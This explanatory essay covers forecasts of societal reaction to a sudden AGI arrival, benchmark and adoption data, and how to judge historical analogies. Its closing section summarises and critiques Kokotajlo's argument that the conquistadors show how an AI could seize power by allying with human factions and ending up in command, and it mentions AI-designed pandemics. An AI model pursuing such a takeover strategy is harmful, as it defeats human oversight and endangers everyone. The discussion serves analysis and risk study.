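# How societies might react to a sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence, and the historical analogies used to predict it

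## What a sudden arrival of AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No society has experienced its arrival, and researchers, forecasters and company heads disagree about whether it would come as a shock, a long adjustment, or a change that most people notice only in hindsight. People's reactions would depend a good deal on which of these happens, and also on what "arrival" means, because the word can refer to several events that may be years apart.

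### Where the line lies

Definitions of AGI differ enough that one system could meet some and not others. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the future of AI, deliberately defines AGI loosely, as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The essay *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* instead uses the term "artificial workers", meaning systems that can perform most jobs, including housework. By that standard, a system that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician but could not do physical work would fall short. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes a definition under which AGI begins when people can rely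 on the output without checking it.

"Transformative AI" means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. A company could build an AGI and change very little with it, if it kept the system to itself or if the system cost more to run than the people it could replace. Many narrower systems might together transform the economy without any of them being general. Fisher and Severini observe that the question of whether AGI would transform society at all comes logically before whether it would do good or harm, and that public debate tends to skip the first question.

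Nobody has found a test for AGI that everyone accepts, partly because AI systems' abilities are uneven. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, uses the term "jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Whether such a system passes a test depends on how much weight the examiner gives to each ability. Tests also become less useful if their questions leak into training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has issued three generations of its puzzles since 2019 and suspects that the first two leaked into training. When its staff gave such a puzzle to Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour codes, which the prompt had not mentioned.

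The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, puts the test-taker into a small game on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level takes the number of actions a fairly typical human needed, divides it by the number the AI needed, and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1%. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

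An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, nearly completed the test in September 2026 under its most favourable conditions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is open-ended. The foundation had warned at the test's launch that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI. The designers therefore treat their test as something an AGI should pass, but not as a way to recognise one.

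### Four events that "arrival" can name

Someone who says that AGI arrived in a certain year might mean that a system reached the capability, that its developer realised this, that the public learned of it, or that the system spread through the economy. These events could happen far apart in time.

- March 2031: a company finishes training a model, a modest step beyond the last one. It could do most office work if it had a good way of keeping notes between tasks. The engineers test it without one and see nothing remarkable.
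- September 2031: an engineer changes how the model stores its notes. Scores leap over a weekend, and by Monday the management knows what it has.
- May 2032: after eight months of secrecy a newspaper prints an internal memo, and most of the world hears about the system within a day.
- 2032 to 2050: firms, hospitals and ministries take the system up as fast as they can rewrite contracts and settle who is liable for mistakes.

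In this example, the capability came from a small step and takes eighteen years to spread, yet it shocked both the developer and the public. Other combinations are possible. If the company had published its results every month, the public would not have been shocked in May. A single training run might produce an enormous jump that the developer needs a year of testing to recognize. Or the capability might improve gradually in public view for a decade, then spread suddenly when a maker of office software switches it on for every customer in one update.

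OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the September entry. The company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better once testers let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The foundation's paper gives a starker example. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness (software that feeds a model information and manages its memory) that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0.0% even with the same harness. Special preparation explains some of this, and the foundation argues that such results are weak evidence of general ability. Still, they make it hard to date the moment when a system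 "can" do something. People may have to settle on a date in hindsight. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that people might later trace AGI to about that time.

A sudden arrival of AGI is a jump in capability, or in public knowledge of it, that comes faster than institutions can adapt. How fast that is depends on the institution, since twelve months is a long time for a stock exchange but very little for a legislature or a school system. The definition leaves out AGI's spread through the economy because much of that spread consists of institutions adapting.

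For the eight months between September and May in the timeline, the developer knows about the system and the public doesn't. This is an information gap, a difference in what two parties know about each other or about what is coming. The developer can also be the less informed party, since it may have little idea what a frightened government would do on hearing the news.

### The dispute over suddenness

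The best-known case for abrupt change is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It describes a feedback loop in which a fictional company uses its AI for AI research, and each generation speeds up development of the next. Within about a year, the systems go from outperforming the best programmers to outperforming people at nearly everything. The company uses its strongest models internally before releasing them, so the gap between what it knows about AI and what the public knows widens as capabilities jump.

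In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that crossing some threshold of capability would bring an abrupt economic break. They separate the invention of a method from the building of products and the adoption of those products, and they argue that the later stages move at the speed of people and organisations. Factories, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they aren't claiming that AI will matter little.

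Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts very fast progress in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which puts his view of capability close to Kokotajlo's. But he thinks people will barely feel it as a rupture, because their expectations will rise with the technology and each advance will soon seem routine. This is a claim about psychology, and Altman has reasons to favor it because he sells the technology.

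Fisher and Severini argue that disputes of this sort come less from technical knowledge than from beliefs about how history moves. They offer some good examples. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a law of accelerating thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off, but holds that a steeper successor always takes over, so total progress keeps growing exponentially. The philosopher Nick Bostrom more carefully makes his forecast conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. No experiment on a current model would decide between these views. Still, the dispute is partly empirical, because two of the speeds involved can be measured.

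Leading AI models improved very quickly on at least one test, ARC-AGI-3. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the plain interface that the foundation uses to compare companies' models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the fair comparison with the March result. Even so, the scores probably exaggerate how suddenly the models improved. The scoring formula involves squaring, which pushes weak performances towards zero, and ARC Prize noticed that a leading model tends to play about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game's rules. A modest gain in the ability to work out rules could therefore produce a large gain in score.

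Adoption moved much more slowly than the test scores, though faster than the electrification of factories. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the period ending 16 November 2025, 17.3% said yes. The share was 21.8% by late July 2026 and 24.6% in the period ending 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the series kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives 17% to 20% for December to May, which is consistent with these figures. The share thus rose about seven percentage points in under eleven months. At that rate, it would pass half of all firms around the end of 2029.

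Adoption figures depend on what counts as use, how firms are weighted, and whether the survey covers firms or individuals. Even a shop that only has a chatbot draft an advertisement counts as having "used AI". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when it weights firms by their number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

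The wording of the survey question also affects the results. Until that month, the Bureau had asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that the share of the largest firms using AI was near 12% under the old question in September 2025 and near 30% under the broader one by February. Much of that increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate how quickly large firms adopted AI. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with AI given as the former name. The first two readings after that were 24.2% and 25.0%, so firms seem to have understood the new term to mean the same software.

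The two speeds also differ in how well people predicted them, which may matter more for public reaction than the pace itself. Firms largely foresaw the adoption. According to TechInformed's summary of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. By contrast, the test result surprised ARC Prize, which built the test. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from machines, even on games that a machine could finish, but Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

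The figures so far are consistent with both views, because one concerns how fast AI capabilities advance and the other how fast people adopt them. The two camps disagree about whether adoption would stay slow once capabilities had advanced far enough. Current adoption figures describe tools that employees have to learn and managers have to fit into existing work. Those who expect abrupt change can argue that a system able to do whole jobs would be more like a new hire and could do much of the fitting-in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reply that liability law, safety testing and distrust would still slow adoption of a more capable system. The Census series doesn't help much to settle this, because nobody has yet offered firms such a system and observed their response. A public shock could come before adoption, since people can be frightened by a system they have only read about.

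### Why forecasters turn to precedent

Forecasters can use trend lines to estimate when a capability might appear, but not to predict how a parliament, a congregation or a bank's depositors would behave the week after. For that, they need cases in which people met something powerful and unfamiliar. No such cases exist for AGI, so they borrow from elsewhere. Many of the borrowed cases are instances of unequal contact, a first meeting between societies that differ greatly in military, technical or organisational power. The conquests of the sixteenth century are the standard example, and some writers use the hypothetical arrival of aliens. An AI system isn't a society, so the term applies only by analogy, and it is unclear whether the stronger party would be the machine or the company or state that owned it.

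*We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* argues that analogies are less helpful for larger and newer changes, and borrows an example from the journalist Derek Thompson. An observer in 1780 could have correctly described the steam engine as a device for pumping water out of coal mines without any idea of how it would affect economic growth. The essay argues that earlier machines replaced some jobs, so we can't use them to predict the effects of a machine that replaces all jobs. It supports this with another analogy, comparing automation to a rocket that falls back to Earth at 99% of orbital velocity but can explore the solar system with slightly more power.

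## How to tell a fair historical analogy from a misleading one

Someone can warn against analogies and then use a rocket as one without being inconsistent, since some analogies are much better than others. Philosophers and psychologists understand fairly well what makes an analogy good, though nobody has reduced it to a formula. Historical analogies have the added problem that the person making the argument chose which piece of history to use.

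### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy compares a known case, the source, with an unknown case, the target. Because the two share some features, the arguer infers that the target also has a further feature of the source, or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who noted in 1785 that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they have inhabitants too.

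The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced useful terms for assessing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a theory of analogy in the 1960s that fits them. The known similarities between two cases are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is everything true of the historical case that nobody has yet been able to check for AGI. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, which is very large for AGI.

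Even a perfect resemblance can be worthless as evidence, so counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance added a little probability unless we knew it to be irrelevant. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, and nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

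In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Cash in a bank run and doors in a theatre fire are not alike, but in both cases there isn't enough for everyone at once and those who go first do best, so anyone who expects the others to rush has a reason to rush too. In her structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, Gentner prefers analogies that carry over a whole interlocking system like this one to analogies that match on isolated points.

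Structural similarity can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match gives the weaker argument. We notice this only because we know how cold affects life.

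Hesse required that the predicted feature be causally related to the shared features in the source case, and that no known difference between the cases affect those causes. This is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning matched the electricity in his laboratory in twelve other respects. His prediction was right, although he knew of no cause that linked those twelve features to the thirteenth. He also proposed an experiment to test it, which forecasters of the reaction to AGI can't do.

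The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a looser version in 2010. There must be a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the predicted one, and there must be no critical difference that would break the connection in the target. In mathematics the connection might be a proof. In predictions about how people will behave, it will nearly always be a cause. (Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so it isn't surprising that his theory comes out of it better than its rivals.)

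Suppose someone predicts that news of AGI would set off something like a bank run. Bank runs happen because the bank pays in full whoever asks first and doesn't have enough cash for everyone. Shares in a software company whose product an AGI could copy may be similar, because the first people to sell get the best price. Jobs are different, because nobody saves a job by quitting early. So the analogy gives some support to a prediction about stock markets and almost none to one about workplaces, even though the news and the fear would be the same in both.

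### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

Officials under pressure rarely reason this carefully. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how the United States decided to intervene in Vietnam. He argues that officials used analogies to work out what kind of situation they were in, how much was at stake, and which options would succeed or be too dangerous, not only to justify policies they had already chosen.

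Three analogies mattered most in the American debate over Vietnam. Munich, where Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, suggested that giving way would invite more aggression. Korea suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a communist north, but also that attacking the north too hard could bring in China, as it had in 1950. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose too, but few of President Johnson's advisers found it persuasive.

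The Korean analogy is Khong's best evidence that officials used history to make decisions and not just to justify them. Officials could have cited Munich to justify any kind of war, but the Korean analogy helps to explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over withdrawal or an all-out attack on the north. Rationalisation is still hard to rule out, since people can rationalise in private memos too. Khong also draws on psychology to explain why officials often use analogies badly. They tend to pick a case that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then hold on to it despite contrary evidence.

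Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on reasoning from history, offered a remedy for misleading analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to War on the Rocks, they wanted decision-makers to sort the facts of a new situation into known, unclear and presumed. Whenever someone brought up a precedent, the group would write down how it resembled and differed from the present case. May advised groups that listed fewer than three similarities and three differences to keep talking.

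Writing the list forces people to state their assumptions. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* applies this to Ukraine. Saying that the West is in a Munich-like situation there is easier than defending the assumption that differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, don't matter.

Lists don't always help, though. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memo that explained, among other things, how South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United Nations had backed the Korean intervention, South Korea had a stable government, and the Korean war had begun with an open invasion across a border. Ball's three points were good, but the administration went to war anyway. After listing the differences, an analyst still has to ask Bartha's question, which is how each difference affects the prediction. An unstable government, for example, might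 remove what had allowed American troops to succeed in Korea.

### Possible, likely, or by the same mechanism

The same precedent can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A precedent most easily supports the claim that something is possible. A single bank run is an existence proof that depositors can panic, but it does not show how often they do. Some writers use the Spanish conquests in this way, to argue that a small group can take over a large society. Strictly, an existence proof covers only the kind of case it came from, and extending it to AGI requires a further argument that nothing about AGI rules the outcome out.

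A claim that an outcome is likely needs a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including those where it did not occur. A claim that a mechanism would operate needs evidence about what caused the outcome in the source and whether the same cause would be present in the target. Even then, a mechanism can operate without producing the outcome. For example, bad news gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money, but a government guarantee of their savings may stop them from doing so.

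People sometimes disagree about an analogy because they have different claims in mind. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets "not unplausible" because its conclusion was so modest. Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. Both could be right if Reid showed that the idea deserved investigation but gave no reason to think it probable.

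In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how often governments take control of a powerful new technology within a year of learning about it. She can think of three cases, and the government took control in all three. To estimate the chance that the next case will go the same way, she uses Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes at the start that every underlying rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Her estimate is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

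A colleague then searches the archives and finds seven more cases, and in all of them the government left the technology alone. With three successes in ten cases, the estimate falls to (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.33.

She did the arithmetic correctly, but on a biased sample. History books record governments seizing new technologies, but rarely mention a ministry that read a report and did nothing. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases are chosen or remembered because of how they ended. If she could only have remembered seizures, she would have counted three out of three whether governments seize new technologies 30% of the time or 90% of the time, so her cases showed that seizures happen but gave almost no evidence of how often.

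The 0.33 estimate isn't very reliable either. The colleague had to decide which technologies counted as powerful, and a looser standard might have added another twenty cases where nothing happened, lowering the estimate to about 0.13. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as independent draws from one pool, but governments copy each other, and AGI may not belong in that pool.

History News Network notes that one of the central case studies in *Thinking in Time* is how American policymakers got the lessons of the 1918 influenza wrong in 1976. A swine flu virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and health officials feared another 1918. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far milder, but people associated swine flu with 1918, which they remembered with horror. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped, partly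 because some of them had developed a rare nerve disorder, and the pandemic never came. The memory of 1918 was a good reason to prepare, since it proved how deadly a flu could be, but it was a much weaker reason to expect that the 1976 virus would be as deadly.

### Five checks

These ideas suggest five questions to ask of any historical analogy.

1. What does the arguer mean it to show? It could be that something is possible, that it is likely, or that a certain mechanism would operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously from giving it a probability. The question about mechanisms comes from Hesse's and Bartha's work on causes.
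2. Is the history accurate? Neustadt and May's sorting of facts into known, unclear and presumed works for the old case as well as the new one.
3. Which causes carry over? This is Hesse's causal condition, in Bartha's looser form.
4. Which differences matter? Neustadt and May supply the list of differences, and Bartha supplies the test of whether any of them breaks the connection.
5. How did the arguer come to choose this case? Base rates and selection effects are ordinary concerns in statistics, and Khong's officials show why they matter for history.

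The answers can't simply be added up, because some flaws matter more than others. An analogy built on a handpicked case can still show that an outcome is possible, but one built on an event that never happened can't show even that. The question about differences is the hardest to answer for AGI. The officials Neustadt and May describe could send someone to Saigon to investigate, but nobody can inspect a society that has just received AGI.

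### Whether to use analogies for AI at all

Analogies can also influence the reaction they are meant to predict. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI. Some describe what AI is, such as a brain or an alien. Others describe how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a slave), what they use it for (a weapon) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). Few of these are historical events, but they matter here because people responding to AGI will probably begin by deciding what sort of thing it is.

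Maas traces the influence of such comparisons through five stages: what inventors build, what academics study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame those problems, and how legislatures and courts handle them. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas says this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In American law, a company's liability for what its chatbot says may depend on whether judges liken the chatbot to an author or to a search engine, which has some legal protection for content from others.

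It's hard to tell from histories like these whether the metaphor caused the policy. The armed forces might have wanted a role in computer security whatever anyone called the network. Maas also cites cleaner evidence from a 2011 experiment. Participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while those who read about a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. The metaphor shifted opinion, but a majority in both groups still favored law-and-order policies.

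Maas holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That makes sense for a regulator deciding which existing law to extend, but not for forecasts, because a prediction based on an analogy, such as that people will panic, can turn out to be false.

Some critics would prefer far fewer analogies. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that modern AI is fundamentally new. He therefore distrusts articles that use a likeness to something else to claim that AI is nothing new, or that it will certainly have a particular effect. Some researchers who study possible contact with extraterrestrials have given similar warnings about analogies in their own field.

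Barak thinks deep learning, the method behind modern AI, resembles human learning more than it resembles statistics. If so, AI models should do better when easy material comes before hard material, as human pupils do, but he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this. By contrast, he criticises the comparison of AI to a new species. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and the comparison suggests that an AI three times "bigger" than us would dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees. Barak identifies what Bartha would call a critical difference between the two cases. Intelligence, he argues, is a collection of many skills that improved together in our ancestors but don't have to improve together in machines.

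Fisher and Severini think that both metaphors and beliefs about how history moves drive the dispute over AGI. One of their examples is Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, who often compares technological growth to an animal population that levels off as it reaches the limits of its habitat. In 2005 he fitted the S-shaped curve of such a population to internet adoption, which he expected to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had said that his figure was only notional, so the miss doesn't count heavily against him. But the case shows that a mathematical model can still depend on an analogy, because somebody has to decide that the new case follows the old curve. Fisher and Severini don't ask anyone to give up analogies, but they want more historians and philosophers in the debate.

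Defenders of analogy usually reply to critics that people who refuse explicit analogies still use unstated ones. Neustadt and May thought that policymakers would reason from history regardless, so it was better to help them do it well. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors makes a similar point about proposals for regulation. People who call for "an FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator, assume that the government should inspect and approve AI systems, while those who prefer "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, assume that the industry should regulate itself. Even plain definitions can carry assumptions. Maas cites a study which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with human performance, which may direct policymakers' attention to future threats.

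Barak's own essay supports the reply. He rejects a comparison of AI to a cost-cutting management consultancy because he expects AI's most exciting uses to create new possibilities, just as digital computers became far more than a cheap replacement for people who calculated by hand. He is predicting from a single historical precedent. Barak wouldn't object to this, since he says he isn't against metaphors and recommends the narrower form "this aspect of AI is like X". That form also makes it much easier to check whether the two cases share causes.

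If people can't avoid analogies, they have reason to examine them, but it doesn't follow that any particular analogy predicts well. Where forecasters have direct evidence, such as how people have responded to existing AI, they may do better to start from that. Still, refusing to compare isn't neutral in a crisis. A prime minister who bans all talk of precedents the day after an AGI announcement still has to put some department in charge, and choosing the defence ministry over the trade ministry treats AGI as more like a weapon than a product.

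## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a model of takeover

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI could take control of the world without being nearly as powerful as everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned that he was not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail. He later weakened the argument in response to criticism, then restored it after reading three long histories.

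### The argument

Kokotajlo thinks three Spanish and Portuguese campaigns show that an entity wouldn't need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He was answering people who thought it would. On their view, a would-be conqueror would have to start as something like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI in a laboratory starts with little money and no army, so it would then need almost godlike technology. Kokotajlo's case against this view has five premises.

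1. In the early 1500s, three small European forces each took control of a region with far more people and wealth than they had.
2. Their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not hugely better.
3. They began with little knowledge of the places they invaded.
4. They quarrelled and sometimes fought with other Europeans while they did it.
5. Three such successes, by men from one small region in one generation, are too many to put down to luck or individual genius.

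He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite all these handicaps, so a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people think.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that the conquistadors' advantage was not overwhelming. If it had been, we could infer nothing from their success about an AI with a modest advantage. Kokotajlo grants that technology mattered, but he doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's equipment, trained to use it and left on their own, would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that experience made the difference. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa.

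In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo offered a model to replace the one he rejected. He said a takeover is mostly a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. The conqueror doesn't have to defeat all rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight, and some rivals change sides without fighting. An AI might therefore start as an adviser to one human faction, help it win, and be giving the orders by the end.

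### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés left Cuba in February 1519 against the governor's wishes, with about 500 soldiers, a few cannons and 13 or 16 horses, depending on the account. On the way inland he fought the Tlaxcalans, who then became his allies. In November he reached Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztecs (or Mexica). Kokotajlo puts the city's population at over 200,000, while some historians estimate far fewer. Cortés took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him for several months.

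In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own landed to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred people at a festival, and its inhabitants rose up and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Smallpox spread through central Mexico that autumn. Cortés returned in 1521 with a large native army and 13 small warships, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

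Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, killed his retinue and captured him. He executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local factions. Three years later the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, besieged them there. The historian Matthew Restall thinks they would probably not have survived the siege without their Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 while it lasted. The last Inca stronghold did not fall until 1572.

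Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, often with local help, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo's accounts of these conquests are mostly accurate, but some of his errors favour his argument. He writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. By his own estimate of 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, the fraction was between 1/160 and 1/600. He describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, but it was an independent state that had been at war with them for decades. He also says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. Afonso failed that year to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, which left his rivals a route for their spices.

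Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan are more damaging to the picture of a small force beating a large one. He gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the force. Restall puts their share below 1% in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), which implies more than 99,000 others if there were 1,000 Spaniards.

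The two armies were therefore about the same size, and the winning coalition may well have been the stronger one. The events of 1521 are thus consistent with the belief that a conqueror needs superior strength. But the Spaniards gained that strength after they arrived in Mexico, which the people Kokotajlo was answering had overlooked.

### Whose victory it was

Many historians would object to the question Kokotajlo began with. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. Stefan Rinke, one of the reviewed authors, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Restall has criticised himself for writing about "native allies", because local leaders often initiated the alliances.

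Those leaders' behaviour during the siege supports this view. In late June 1521, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, about a tenth of the company. According to Restall, tens of thousands of the attackers then went home to their families and fields. They came back in July, when the defenders were starving and had retreated to one district of the island. They seem to have been judging for themselves whether the war was worth fighting, rather than obeying Cortés.

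According to Kirkus Reviews, one of Restall's later books credits the conquest more to indigenous leaders who had been waiting to rise against Moctezuma than to the Spanish. Many Mexicans have judged those leaders more harshly, as traitors. In an essay published by Oxford University Press (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo treats the claim that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their people as a myth. The charge assumes that everyone in Mexico belonged to one people, an idea no Tlaxcalan of 1519 would have recognised.

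It may be a similar mistake to treat humanity as a single group when predicting the reaction to AGI. Governments, companies and political movements that already have enemies might consider how AGI could help them before they consider whether it threatens everyone.

The historians' account fits Kokotajlo's diplomatic model better than it fits his original summary. It also leaves open whether the Spaniards used their allies or the allies used them. When the siege ended, Restall says, the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were in a position to dominate the region, and 1,000 Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico. A Tlaxcalan in 1522 could reasonably have thought that Tlaxcala had won. The Spaniards and their allies fought for another 26 years in and around the former empire.

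Kokotajlo reasonably replies that the important date is when the locals lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, which could come decades before the invaders had full control. By that standard, the slow spread of Spanish rule is not reassuring. But the date is hard to identify, even in hindsight. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed Cortés's battered force when it retreated to them in 1520, but they had sensible reasons not to.

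### Disease

Soon after the essay appeared, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objected that it had neglected the main cause of the conquests' success, which was disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases eventually killed most of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and then his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late 19th century. Barnett thought the conquests were a better warning about pandemics designed by AI than about AI skilled at diplomacy.

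Kokotajlo replied that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's success, and that it made less difference in the Americas than Barnett supposed. A conquest might suggest that a force with a small advantage can take over a region 10,000 times its size. If disease had removed 90% of the region's strength, the conquest would instead suggest that such a force can take over a region 1,000 times its size, which is still alarming.

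Barnett denied that strength falls in proportion to population. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses its commanders and harvests, and it may stop functioning. Another participant in the discussion summarised his position as saying that such a society loses at least 99.9% of its power. A 99.9% loss would cut Kokotajlo's ratio from 10,000 to 10, and it isn't very surprising that a well-armed force could defeat an opponent ten times as strong during a civil war.

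Kokotajlo conceded part of the point and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He then decided to read some history, and published his predictions first. He was 80% confident that the numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies killed by disease were within a factor of ten of each other. He was also 80% confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and 60% confident that he would find evidence that disease helped the Spanish keep control afterwards. After the first book, he judged the first two predictions correct and the third probably wrong. After two more, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been right.

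The predictions support Kokotajlo less than this suggests, because he graded them himself and the 10% threshold is low. If smallpox had raised Cortés's chances from 10% to 90%, the prediction would still count as correct, even though Barnett would be right about the main cause. But Kokotajlo only wanted to show that such conquests can happen, and a 10% chance is enough for that.

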